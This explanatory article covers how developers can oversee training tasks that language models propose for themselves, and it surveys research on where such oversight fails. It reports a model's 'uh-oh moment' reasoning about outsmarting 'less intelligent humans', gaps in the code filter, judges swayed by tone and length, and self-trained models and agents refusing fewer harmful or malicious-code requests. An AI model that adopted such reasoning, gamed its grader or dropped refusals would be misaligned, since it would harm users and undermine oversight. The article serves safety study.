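# Oversight of training tasks that a model proposes for itself

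## How does a model set its own training tasks, and where could an overseer look?

A self-proposed task is a training problem that a language model writes while its own training is under way. The model invents the problem as the proposer and attempts it as the solver, and the outcome changes how it behaves in both roles. The method spares developers the work of collecting problems, and it has raised scores in mathematics and programming. However, developers no longer have a finished body of training material that somebody can read before training begins, so they need another way to keep hazardous content out of the tasks, to notice if the tasks start to train the model in manipulation, and to detect drift, the movement of the tasks away from the subject, difficulty or variety that the developers intended.

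With a human-written dataset, people write or collect the problems and finalize the list before training starts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people decide which sources to use, where the subject ends, how hard the problems should be, what to filter out and how often each kind of problem appears. The survey treats these decisions as an obstacle because they limit what a model can learn, but the same limits make oversight easier. An auditor can search the list, count its subjects, delete an entry, and know that the model will train only on the problems listed.

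Self-proposing systems grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a number that rates it, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The reward is verifiable when a fixed rule can produce the number, for instance by comparing a calculation with the known result or by running code against tests. The program that applies the rule is called the verifier, though in some systems a second model does this job. People don't have to grade the model's work, but they still have to supply each problem along with its answer or tests. Yang and colleagues point out that this becomes expensive in expert subjects.

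### The loop, step by step

In May 2025 a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing also dropped the supplied problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which starts from a pretrained language model, a Python interpreter and one example task (a function that returns its input). The model writes everything else it trains on. Before the training loop begins, it generates an initial set of tasks modelled on the example.

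Each turn starts with the model proposing a task. The training software picks six earlier tasks at random from the task pool, the growing store of accepted tasks, and places them under standing instructions to propose something new and different from all six. The model replies with some reasoning, a short Python program and an input for that program.

The proposal then goes to the data gate, the test that a task must pass before it enters training. The gate runs the program on the input and rejects the proposal if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses certain forbidden modules or gives different results on two runs. A valid program's output becomes the answer key. This lets the system work without people, because running the program produces the answer even if the model could not.

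If the proposer has delivered too few valid tasks to fill the batch, older tasks from the pool are added. The same model then acts as the solver. Under a different prompt, it receives a task with one part missing, writes out its reasoning, and supplies the missing part. Python checks the answer. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for a reply that breaks the required format. The proposer receives a separate reward that depends on how hard the task turned out to be, or −1 if the proposal fails the gate.

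A single update then trains the model in both roles. The software measures each reward against the average for its own role and type of task, so proposals are not compared with answers. But both roles use the same weights, so what the model learns from writing tasks carries over to solving them, and vice versa.

Even this academic experiment produces up to 96,000 proposals in a run. Zhao and colleagues list 64 proposals for each of three task types at each of 500 training steps. A person who spent one minute on each proposal would need 1,600 hours.

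### Three puzzles from one program

Every task in Absolute Zero is a puzzle about a program, an input and an output, and the three types of task differ in which of these the solver has to find. One program from the paper takes a list of numbers between 0 and 4, changes each 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 0, leaves any 4 as it is, and returns the sum of the new list. The list [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 1, 0], so the output is 4.

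In the first type, deduction, the solver gets the program and the input [1, 2, 3] and has to predict the output, 4. In abduction, it gets the program and the output 4 and has to find an input that produces it. The verifier accepts [1, 2, 3], [4] or [0, 0] as correct because it runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the results.

An induction task hides the program from the solver. The proposer takes an existing program from the pool, invents a set of inputs for it (ten, in this example) and writes a message to help the solver. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also gets the other half right. A program that only memorised the visible pairs would fail on the hidden ones.

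Most of the proposed tasks are innocuous. Zhao and colleagues mention string manipulation, dynamic programming and the area of a triangle by Heron's formula. A small deterministic program with no access to files or networks leaves limited room for anything hazardous. But the researchers would like to extend the approach to the web, world simulators, scientific experiments and agents that carry out longer jobs, where there is much more room for hazards.

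### What the proposer earns

A proposer that earned its reward whenever the solver failed would drift towards impossible problems, and one that earned it for every success would write trivial ones. Absolute Zero uses a learnability reward, which is meant to favour tasks from which the solver can still learn something. For every proposed task the solver makes eight attempts. If *s* is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

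- 0, if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1;
- 1 − *s*, otherwise.

Two successes in eight attempts give *s* = 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. Zero or eight successes give a reward of 0. The table compares these rewards with those from a variant, 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, which is highest when exactly half the attempts succeed. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tried this variant in the same system.

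| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | Variant that peaks at half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, Absolute Zero's rule gives the proposer the highest reward for a task that the solver gets right once in eight tries, even though the stated aim is moderate difficulty. Chance explains most of the gap. If the solver succeeds on each attempt independently with probability *p*, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. The first term is the average failure rate, and the second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail and the proposer gets nothing. The expected reward is highest when *p* is about 0.26, or roughly one success in four attempts, because the solver too often fails all eight attempts at much harder tasks.

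As the solver improves, tasks that once earned the proposer a high reward become easy, and the proposer has to come up with harder ones. Chae and colleagues checked this by collecting 800 deduction tasks from different stages of a run and having models attempt each one eight times. The later tasks were harder and drew longer answers. With their variant reward, accuracy on a validation set ended 2% lower.

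The reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, not on what the task is about. This matters for oversight because, if tasks on an unwelcome subject were at the right level of difficulty, the formula would favour them just as it favours good puzzles about lists.

### Why developers want this

Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, with no outside tasks. They averaged its scores on three programming benchmarks and on six mathematical ones, and the mean of the two averages rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The programming average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and the mathematics average from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was a Python puzzle. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated samples, reached a combined score of 48.6. Larger models gained more (5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 13.2 at 14 billion),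 while Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model from Meta, gained only 3.2.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the tasks. The starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and there is some doubt about how much the loop adds to that. Chae and colleagues let the trained and untrained models make many attempts at each benchmark problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained model did better when given few attempts, but with many attempts the untrained model caught up and came out slightly ahead, by a margin that was not statistically significant. They think this suggests that the training mostly makes the model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes, and they argue on theoretical grounds that self-play cannot lead it to solutions that were completely out of its reach before. This weakens the claim about capability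 but is less reassuring about safety, since bad behaviour that a model shows once in a thousand attempts is a different problem from the same behaviour shown every time.

Other systems keep the basic loop but change its parts. In R-Zero, as Yang and colleagues describe it, a challenger writes questions for a separate solver. No interpreter supplies the correct answers, so the solver learns from the majority vote among sampled answers. SPICE draws its problems from documents. SCOPE does the same for open-ended questions, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to write the marking scheme and grade the answers. Votes and grades are weaker evidence of correctness than a program's output, and a mistake the model makes consistently can be accepted as correct.

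### How accepted tasks come back

In Absolute Zero, the gate adds every valid task to the pool before the solver sees it, whatever reward the task later earns. This matters more for oversight than its place in the paper suggests. A task that proves trivial or impossible earns the proposer no reward but stays in the pool.

From there, the software may show it to the proposer as one of the six examples, give the proposer its program as the basis for an induction task, or use it to fill a short batch for the solver. So an unwanted task needs to get through the gate only once before it can serve as a pattern for others. The instruction to write something different from the examples discourages plain copying, but the proposer can still pick up a theme or a style from them.

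Two trials by Zhao and colleagues give some idea of how strong this influence is. In one, on the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proposer always got the same fixed prompt and never saw earlier tasks. The mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1 and the programming average from 55.2 to 54.4. In the other, they stocked the initial pool with problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Programming scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the usual level, while mathematics scores were lower than in the standard setup. The contents of the pool evidently affect how the model turns out. But these results are benchmark scores, and nobody traced a single odd task through the pool to see how many later tasks it gave rise to.

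Early tasks appear in the proposer's prompt far more often than late ones. The draw is uniform, so every task in the pool has the same chance at any given moment, but an early task stays eligible for longer and competes with fewer others at the start. Suppose that, for one task type, the model makes 64 proposals per step and sees six examples for each. Suppose also that the pool starts with 256 tasks, every proposal passes the gate and no task leaves. By step 250, a task that entered at step 10 would have appeared in the prompt about 17 times, and one that entered at step 200 about once. An overseer with limited time could usefully spend much of it on the first few dozen steps.

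### Seven places to look

Each stage of the loop leaves traces that a developer can in principle examine. The proposer's instructions, the gate's rules and the reward formula exist before training starts, and everything else is created during the run.

1. The proposer's instructions are the nearest thing left to a human-written curriculum. Zhao and colleagues ask there for a puzzle that demands long multi-step reasoning, tell the model that it is meant as an IQ test, and list difficulty and creativity among the criteria. A person can read the whole text in a few minutes. How closely the proposer will follow it is another matter.

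2. The proposed task includes more than code. Programs carry comments, and induction tasks carry a free-form message on which the designers place no constraints at the gate. An overseer might be tempted to strip out such text, but when Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the programs, performance dropped significantly. Their explanation is that comments pass useful hints from proposer to solver.

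3. The data gate is the last point at which anyone can stop a task before it affects the weights. A developer can add tests here and keep a log of what they reject. In Absolute Zero a rejected proposal also costs the proposer a point, so a new test would train the proposer as well as filter its output. It might learn to avoid the forbidden material, or it might learn to write versions that the test misses.

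4. The solver's written reasoning gives some idea of what the model takes from a task. There is a lot of it, it grows longer as the tasks get harder, and it is not always tidy: one published example slips from English into Chinese halfway through. The proposer reasons in writing too, and deserves the same attention, since the worrying passage that Zhao and colleagues call their "uh-oh moment" reads like a proposer planning a task.

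5. The reward is a number, so a developer can record it for every task at almost no cost and watch for sudden changes. It says little about their cause. A high success rate may mean that a task was easy, or that it gave the answer away, as some of Absolute Zero's programs did through stray variables. The designers tried removing these, saw performance fall, and left them in.

6. The task pool is the closest substitute for the old dataset. An overseer can search it, sample from it and count its subjects, at any time and without interrupting the run. Deleting a task keeps it from coming back as an example, though the updates that the model has already made on it remain.

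7. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. An overseer can put a fixed set of test questions to it, compare the results with those of an earlier copy, and restore the earlier copy if something has gone wrong. This is the only one of the seven that measures the effect of training directly, and it can catch a problem that slipped past everything else. It does so late, and a bad result gives no indication of which of several thousand tasks to blame.

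## What have the builders said about safety, and what checks did they build in?

In the paper that introduced Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues report among their main findings that the version they trained from Llama-3.1-8B "occasionally produces concerning chains of thought". (A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) They print one example and call it the "uh-oh moment".

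### The "uh-oh moment"

In the passage, from step 132 of a training run, the model sets out to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output is extremely hard to work out from its input, to keep other models guessing and "your peers puzzling". The model writes that the aim is "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" and that this is "for the brains behind the future".

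The published figure does not label the model's role, but the model was almost certainly inventing a task. A solver would already have been given a program and would not have needed to design one, and the proposer's instructions call for this kind of function, a hard IQ-test puzzle. The alarming words appear in the model's reasoning about that task, and the figure omits the function it then wrote.

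Much of the passage looks less strange given this assignment. The learnability reward is highest when the solver nearly always fails, so training rewards the proposer for outsmarting a machine. But the instructions don't mention peers, less intelligent people or the brains behind the future. The model added these itself. Even so, the passage describes no plan beyond setting a very hard puzzle.

The passage is weak evidence that self-proposed tasks make a model dangerous. Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" but don't say exactly how many, or how many outputs they read. By step 132, a run on their published settings has prompted the proposer for about 25,000 tasks. A handful of odd passages would be very rare among 25,000 but a serious finding among fifty.

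There is also no comparison with the model before training. Llama-3.1-8B might write this sort of thing just as often when it first receives the proposer's instructions. The researchers could have made this comparison, because they had already compared benchmark scores for the untrained Llama and for a version trained by reinforcement learning on supplied problems. Giving all three models the same instructions and counting the results would help separate the effect of self-proposed tasks from that of the starting model or of reinforcement learning in general. The group announced that it was releasing its code, models and logs, so someone else could still do this.

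A second example from the same Llama model is a reason to be careful with anything it writes about its own thinking. The model had to predict what a function that tests whether a word begins with "code" would return for the input "cookie". It wrote that one of the variables contained "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program, and reasoned that the test would succeed. But it then answered, correctly, that the function returns False. Zhao and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had become better at keeping track of a program's state. It looks more like a right answer after wrong reasoning, and in training it would receive full reward because the verifier checks only the answer.

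The proposer's reward also does not depend on its reasoning. If the function that followed the "outsmart" passage passed the data gate and turned out to be hard, the update would make the whole reply slightly more likely, including the boast. The boast would not enter the task pool, which stores programs, inputs, outputs and messages but no reasoning. It could reach later proposers only through the changed weights, or if the model repeated it in a comment or a message.

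Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that they "did not address how to safely manage" a system made of self-improving parts, and they conclude that the method "still necessitates oversight". They call for more work on safety-aware training, but do not say who should oversee such a run, what that person should look at, or what findings would justify stopping it.

### What Absolute Zero's gate tests

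The first of the gate's three tests checks only that a program runs and returns something. The second, called "program safety", rejects programs that use any of fifteen listed Python modules. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a precaution against packages that might harm the Python environment. Four of the modules let a program start other processes or threads (`subprocess`, `multiprocessing`, `threading` and `pebble`), and another four give access to system functions and settings. The rest include the clock, the calendar and the random-number generator, which pose little danger but would make a program's output vary.

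The list has gaps even as protection for the computer. The paper names `shutil`, a module that can delete whole folders, as an example of a restricted package, but the printed list omits it, along with Python's usual modules for network connections. The proposer's instructions forbid file access and network requests, but the model may not follow them. For safer execution, the researchers recommend replacing the code runner they used with an outside service such as E2B.

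The third test compares two runs of the same program. This keeps the verifier simple, since it is hard to mark a prediction when the program's output changes every time. Zhao and colleagues used only two runs to save computing time. A program that chose at random between two outputs would pass half the time, which helps explain why the random-number module is on the forbidden list.

None of these checks involves reading the task. Suppose the proposer wrote a function that stored a script for talking a pensioner out of her savings, and returned the number of words in the script with more than five letters. The function would run, use no forbidden module and return the same number twice, so it would enter the pool. A model probably wouldn't learn much about fraud from counting those words, but the checks would pass the script just as they would pass a list of fruit.

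The message that goes with an induction task is less restricted. The proposer's instructions allow any form as long as the message does not give away the code, and the gate does not check even that. The one message printed in full is a harmless question about whether the solver can work out the rule. In a system that covered more subjects, though, unchecked free text passed between two roles that train together would be an obvious first place for an overseer to look.

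When a neural network scores the answers, a model can learn to write whatever scores well, whether or not it is true. Zhao and colleagues argue that their design is safer in this respect because feedback from a real environment helps to prevent the problem. The argument is a good one within limits, since a confident tone does not affect the result when Python checks an answer. But the protection covers only the correctness of answers, not the subject of the tasks, and it is lost once a system moves on to work that no program can mark.

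### When a language model does the checking

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on long-form questions, summaries, plans and pieces of writing. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. The solver, which hasn't seen the article, has to find the information by searching.

The frozen copy of the original model that serves as judge also runs the data gate, which checks that each task is about the article and refers to people, places or things the solver can identify. If a task fails, the proposer gets no reward for its difficulty but can still get credit for correct formatting. The solver trains on a task only if its average grade on that task is also between 0.2 and 0.8, which excludes the easiest and hardest tasks.

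These tests greatly affect the quality of training. When Kwan and colleagues removed them in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the proposer moved towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still got the solver middling grades. In another experiment, they kept the tests but removed a penalty for long answers. The judge tended to favour longer answers, so the solver wrote more and more, and eventually cut its reasoning short to make room.

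| Version of SCOPE (Qwen3-8B) | Average benchmark score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.7 |
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Without the gate's quality tests | 37.4 |
| Without the penalty for long answers | 32.8 |

After two rounds, the weakened versions still scored close to the full system, and the damage became clear only in the third. That delay should worry anyone who relies on benchmark scores as a warning. Someone reading a sample of the tasks might well have noticed earlier that the tasks were no longer about the articles.

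Kwan and colleagues are more specific about harmful content than the builders of Absolute Zero. They warn that the proposer may write tasks that spread medical misinformation or repeat stereotypes from the source documents, and that training the solver on these tasks could carry the harm from one round to the next. They say their gate partly helps by removing malformed and irrelevant tasks, but that its tests "do not screen for harmful content explicitly". They recommend that future deployments filter content when the proposer writes a task and monitor the training material for "harmful topic drift".

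The relevance test may favor some harmful tasks. If an article contains a stereotype about a named group, a task that asks the solver to explain the stereotype as fact could pass because it refers to something identifiable and stays close to its source. The judge writes its criteria from the same article, so it might then give marks for repeating the stereotype. A separate content filter would have to catch this, and its reliability would need its own assessment.

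The published evaluation can't show whether any of this happened. SCOPE's fifteen benchmarks cover research, planning, writing, help for users and factual questions, but none tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. One of them, HealthBench, scores answers about health, and Qwen3-8B's score on it rose from 25.9 to 28.1 over three rounds. This is mildly reassuring about medical misinformation, but an average can rise while a few answers get worse.

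SCOPE also uses a KL penalty, which penalises the trained model as its word probabilities move away from those of the original model. The method is common in reinforcement learning. SCOPE gives it a small weight of 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues switched it off for Absolute Zero. Neither paper presents its choice as a safety decision. The penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, good or bad, and does not single out harmful changes.

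### How easily a judge can be swayed

SCOPE's marks come from a language model, so its safety depends partly on what that model scores highly. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models as judges on 150 examples, 50 each in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. They measured how often the judges preferred the right answer with and without a rubric (a list of marking criteria).

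When tone was the distraction, judges without a rubric were right 48% to 62% of the time, not much better than chance, while judges with one were right 66% to 94% of the time. Rubrics also helped when length was the distraction, but accuracy was still only 66% to 82%. With 50 examples of each kind, one answer changes a score by two percentage points, so small differences between judges mean little. The general pattern is consistent with SCOPE, which uses rubrics and still needed a penalty for long answers.

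The result on tone matters more to an overseer than the result on length. A solver that earns higher marks for sounding confident will learn to sound confident, even if none of the proposed tasks are about persuasion.

### A curriculum that somebody can read first

*ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) describes a system meant to keep a model's knowledge up to date. A person names a field, and an agent plans a list of topics, searches the web, and writes questions and answers with their sources. The system trains the target model on these, tests it, trains it again on the questions it missed, and revises the plan. These are not strictly self-proposed tasks, because the research agent is a separate model that is not trained with the target, but no human writes the training material.

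The example fields include new versions of Python, academic trends, and recent CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software security flaws). A model that knows the latest flaws is useful both to people who repair systems and to people who attack them. Testing whether its answers are accurate can't distinguish between these uses, so the content of the tasks matters too.

Most of the automatic checks in ALAS concern form, so a dangerous answer that is properly formatted would pass them. The software repairs broken formatting, looks for missing fields, checks that web addresses look plausible, and removes near-duplicates. Two other features bear more directly on oversight. The system stores the source address and retrieval time of every example, so an auditor can trace a bad answer to the page it came from. Developers can also restrict sensitive sources to an approved list of websites, though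 this doesn't mean that everything on those websites has been approved.

Atreja's system has a "dry-run" mode, in which it plans the topics and writes all the questions and answers, then stops before any training. Atreja offers this mainly to save money, but it may be the most useful feature for oversight. It lets reviewers see the full list of tasks before training, as they could with a human-written dataset, though only for one round at a time.

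With Absolute Zero, a developer could review tasks no more than one step ahead, because each update changes the proposer that writes the next tasks. In each round, SCOPE collects a filtered set of tasks before the solver trains on them, so a three-round run would give a developer three natural points to pause and review the tasks. Kwan and colleagues don't propose such a review, but it would require little change to the design.

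The evidence for ALAS needs some caution. Atreja reports that average accuracy on questions about new developments rose from 15% to 90%, but the paper's introduction contains the placeholder "XX% → YY%" where an example result should be. The case for the dry run depends on the order of the system's steps, not on those figures.

### Does the loop make unsafe reasoning grow?

Each of these checks applies to a single task or answer. Yu and colleagues are more concerned with how repetition affects tasks and answers, and they separate risks that arise inside the self-play loop from those that come from outside, such as poisoned documents, false feedback and tampering with the judge. A system that reuses old tasks can train on the same poisoned one many times, so a small contamination may have a larger effect than it would in a dataset that the model trains on once.

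They count unsafe reasoning among the inside risks and give the "outsmart" passage as an example. They fear that the solver will reinforce such patterns over many rounds if nothing outside the loop corrects it. The passage supports this less well than they suggest. It seems to be the work of a proposer, so the reward for setting hard tasks would reinforce it first, though it could still affect the solver through the shared weights. One passage from one step also can't show that such reasoning grows during training. Showing that would require counting similar passages at several steps, such as 50, 132 and 500, and nobody has published such a count for this model.

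Yu and colleagues make a stronger case about errors, because majority voting can reward a consistent mistake and entrench it. They also warn that early biases in topic choice can build up without immediately showing in benchmark scores, much as SCOPE's generic tasks stayed hidden until the third round.

To test how much the starting material matters, the researchers had several models write 1,000 queries each, with and without examples to work from. Without examples, the models covered clearly different ranges of subjects, which the researchers attributed to what each had learned in its original training. On the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 without examples. The best method with examples, which drew on a whole set of 175 existing instructions, scored 29.1. A proposer that starts from almost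 nothing, as Absolute Zero's does, therefore bases much of its first curriculum on its own tendencies, so no developer has chosen those subjects.

The paper's remedies are untested proposals. Under some of them, developers would record where every data item came from, look for unusual patterns, and go back to a secure checkpoint if they found any. They would also have the evaluator mark random samples a second time, and would hold back the whole batch if the two sets of marks differed too much. This would detect an evaluator that had changed or become erratic, but not one that made the same mistake both times.

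Yu and colleagues suggest two other remedies, both aimed at the reasoning. One is to give credit for individual steps, so that a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as the "codecandide" answer, would no longer earn full marks. The other is a KL penalty that applies only to unsafe steps. Both need a way to recognise a bad step, which can be hard. Half of the "outsmart" passage, for example, is a fair description of the assignment. Penalising alarming sentences could also teach the model to leave them out while writing the same tasks, and the overseer would then lose one of the few places where a problem might show.

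## Does training on harmless-looking self-proposed tasks make a model less safe?

*Absolute Zero* measured how well its models did at mathematics and programming, but not how often they agreed to harmful requests. The models were released, so other researchers could check. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them with the versions of Qwen2.5 they were trained from. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads somewhere the developers did not intend. It also covers agents that change their own memory, tools or working procedure, but its self-training experiments bear most directly on self-proposed tasks.

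### Four Absolute Zero models before and after

The researchers gave the models harmful requests from four collections. HarmBench has 400, which they used without any trick wording. HEx-PHI has 300, covering ten kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and SALAD-Bench has about 21,000. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware, and only the Coder models were tested on it. The table gives percentages, and higher is safer. For the first three collections, it shows the safe rate, which is the percentage of replies that a judge model considered safe. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the percentage of requests that the model refused.

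| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell, some modestly. On HarmBench, the smaller general model gave 18 more unsafe replies out of 400, and a different 400 requests might have shown a smaller or larger gap. The SALAD-Bench results are harder to attribute to chance, because a six-point fall there means about 1,300 more unsafe replies.

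Refusals fell most for malicious code requests. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards. It was trained only on Python puzzles, which may explain why the drop was largest in programming, although nobody has tested that explanation.

Some of the other scores could reflect greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm. On HEx-PHI, Shao and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it carried out the harmful instruction completely, so a muddled attempt counted as safe. Training that made the model better at following instructions would therefore lower its safe rate. This can't explain the RedCode-Gen result, because only a clear refusal, not broken code, counted in the model's favour there.

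Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves, for 200 steps on each of the two 7-billion-parameter models, and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. The smoothed scores fell over the run. They conclude that the damage to safety builds up gradually as training continues.

### Agents that plan and act

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by attempting increasingly difficult tasks, which a separate model sets based on what SEAgent can already do. Shao and colleagues compared SEAgent with its starting model, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, on 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky situations for such agents. The starting model completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of tasks, and SEAgent did so in 55.3%. On tasks involving phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal people's details, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

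In one test, the user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media. The trained agent opened an image editor and started on the task. According to the researchers, the original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, and training removed that ability.

The results for individual categories come from very few tasks, and the number of tasks apparently sometimes differed before and after. On tasks involving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs), the unsafe share fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. In a category this small, those percentages fit four of nine tasks before and one of eight after, and the same small number of tasks couldn't produce both. The overall rise is better evidence than the change in any one category.

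AgentGen, the third system, has language models write environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on records of how to complete them. The trained agent scored lower than its starting model on the 2,000 cases of Agent-SafetyBench. This is less direct evidence about self-proposed tasks, because the tasks are written before training begins. But the starting model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so the decline isn't limited to models with little safety training.

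### The tasks contained nothing to object to

Shao and colleagues looked through the problems and solutions that Absolute Zero generated while training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and found ordinary programming tasks with no explicitly harmful content. They don't say how many they examined or how, but nothing in their account suggests that the model learned from bad examples.

They then collected every task that the model had solved correctly, together with its solution, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies given answers instead of earning rewards for its own. The starting model's safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5%. After Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning it was 63.5%, and after supervised fine-tuning it was 52.25%.

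The decline does not depend on a live loop, since training on a fixed file of harmless puzzles and correct answers reduced safety more than the loop that had produced the file. The researchers take this as a hint that "optimization pressure", the push to do better at the task, is a primary cause. That goes further than the experiment allows, because they changed the whole training method and not just the strength of the push.

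One possible explanation is that safety training is shallow. Developers usually add it late, after a model has learned from vast amounts of text, and Qi and colleagues, cited by Shao and colleagues, argue that it mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal may still help with a harmful request if its reply begins another way. Training it to go straight to the answer could change those first words, even if none of the training tasks involve a dangerous subject.

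This account fits an assistant such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct better than it fits the Absolute Zero models, which started from pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 that had not yet been trained to be assistants. About a third of their HarmBench replies were unsafe before self-training began. Any caution they had was probably a weak tendency picked up from pretraining, so their decline in safety is little evidence of how self-training would affect a carefully trained assistant.

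Shao and colleagues also tried to restore the smaller general model's safety after self-training. They used a short course of direct preference optimisation, a method in which the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. With 1,000 pairs from a public safety dataset, the safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64% before self-training. The researchers call this partly effective. The number of safe replies had fallen by 18 during self-training and rose by 13 after the repair. The remaining gap of five in 400 is too small to tell partial recovery from full recovery. The repair also needs safety examples from outside the loop, which removes some of the appeal of a system that makes its own data.

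### A less uniform set of results

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested a supervisor model for self-training loops. For comparison, they also trained six models without the supervisor, which makes these runs a useful second test of the same question. Four used Absolute Zero's method and started from Instruct versions of Qwen2.5. The other two used R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, and started from pretrained versions of Qwen3.

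The table gives attack success rates, so lower is safer. The average weights HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench equally. The last column comes from a separate test of 41 cases, which shows the model six invented records of past conversations. In these records, shortcuts such as giving refunds nobody asked for earned high ratings. The model then gets a new request and passes if it does not take the shortcut.

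| Starting model and method | Average attack success (%) | HarmBench (%) | SALAD-Bench (%) | Shortcut cases passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6 → 24.1 | 13.8 → 13.8 | 23.0 → 47.1 | 22 → 24 |
| 7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9 → 19.7 | 23.5 → 11.5 | 19.3 → 30.5 | 23 → 15 |
| Coder-7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2 → 21.1 | 25.0 → 23.3 | 21.4 → 31.1 | 24 → 22 |
| Coder-14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7 → 15.6 | 8.1 → 9.2 | 21.6 → 24.6 | 30 → 27 |
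| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 20.1 → 16.0 | 20.3 → 16.0 | 21.8 → 18.3 | 23 → 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 19.2 → 12.8 | 22.3 → 13.5 | 19.1 → 13.9 | 25 → 14 |

Average attack success rose in three of the four Absolute Zero models and fell slightly in the other. It fell clearly in both R-Zero models. Shao and colleagues summarise their results as a consistent decline in safety, and Shi and colleagues describe safety degradation in both Absolute Zero and R-Zero models. Yet in their table, the R-Zero models comply with fewer harmful requests than before training.

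The measured change in safety depends heavily on the test. Most of the rise in the Absolute Zero averages comes from SALAD-Bench. The smallest model's average rose by 8.5 points although its HarmBench score did not change. For the general 7-billion-parameter model, attack success halved on HarmBench but rose by more than eleven points on SALAD-Bench. An overseer who ran only one of these tests on that model would have been reassured by HarmBench or alarmed by SALAD-Bench.

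Resistance to shortcuts fell in five of the six models. The change was only two or three cases in two of those five and in the model that improved. The large falls were in the general 7B model and the two R-Zero models, which were also the three whose average attack success had dropped. Qwen3-8B, for example, passed every financial case before training and only 40% afterwards, while it became better at refusing harmful requests. But the test relies on misleading records that the researchers inserted, so it measures how easily a model follows a bad precedent. It does not show that the model invented the shortcut in training.

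It is not clear why R-Zero had a different result. Its starting models had no assistant training, but neither did those in Shao and colleagues' experiments, where attacks succeeded more often after training. R-Zero also differs from Absolute Zero in its tasks, its way of deciding the right answer and its model family. Its runs lasted 60 steps, while Absolute Zero's lasted between 130 and 400. Any of these differences could matter, and Shi and colleagues did not vary them separately. They averaged three rounds of testing for each model, which reduces noise in the scores but doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

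### Harmless experience without any training

Some agents improve without any change to their weights by keeping notes on past tasks and consulting them when a similar one comes up. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models in such systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The agents first collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful ones.

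Attack success rose for every model on each of the three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests web agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length left attack success at 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude, so the longer prompt alone did not explain the increase. Retrieving more notes at a time made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless by itself.

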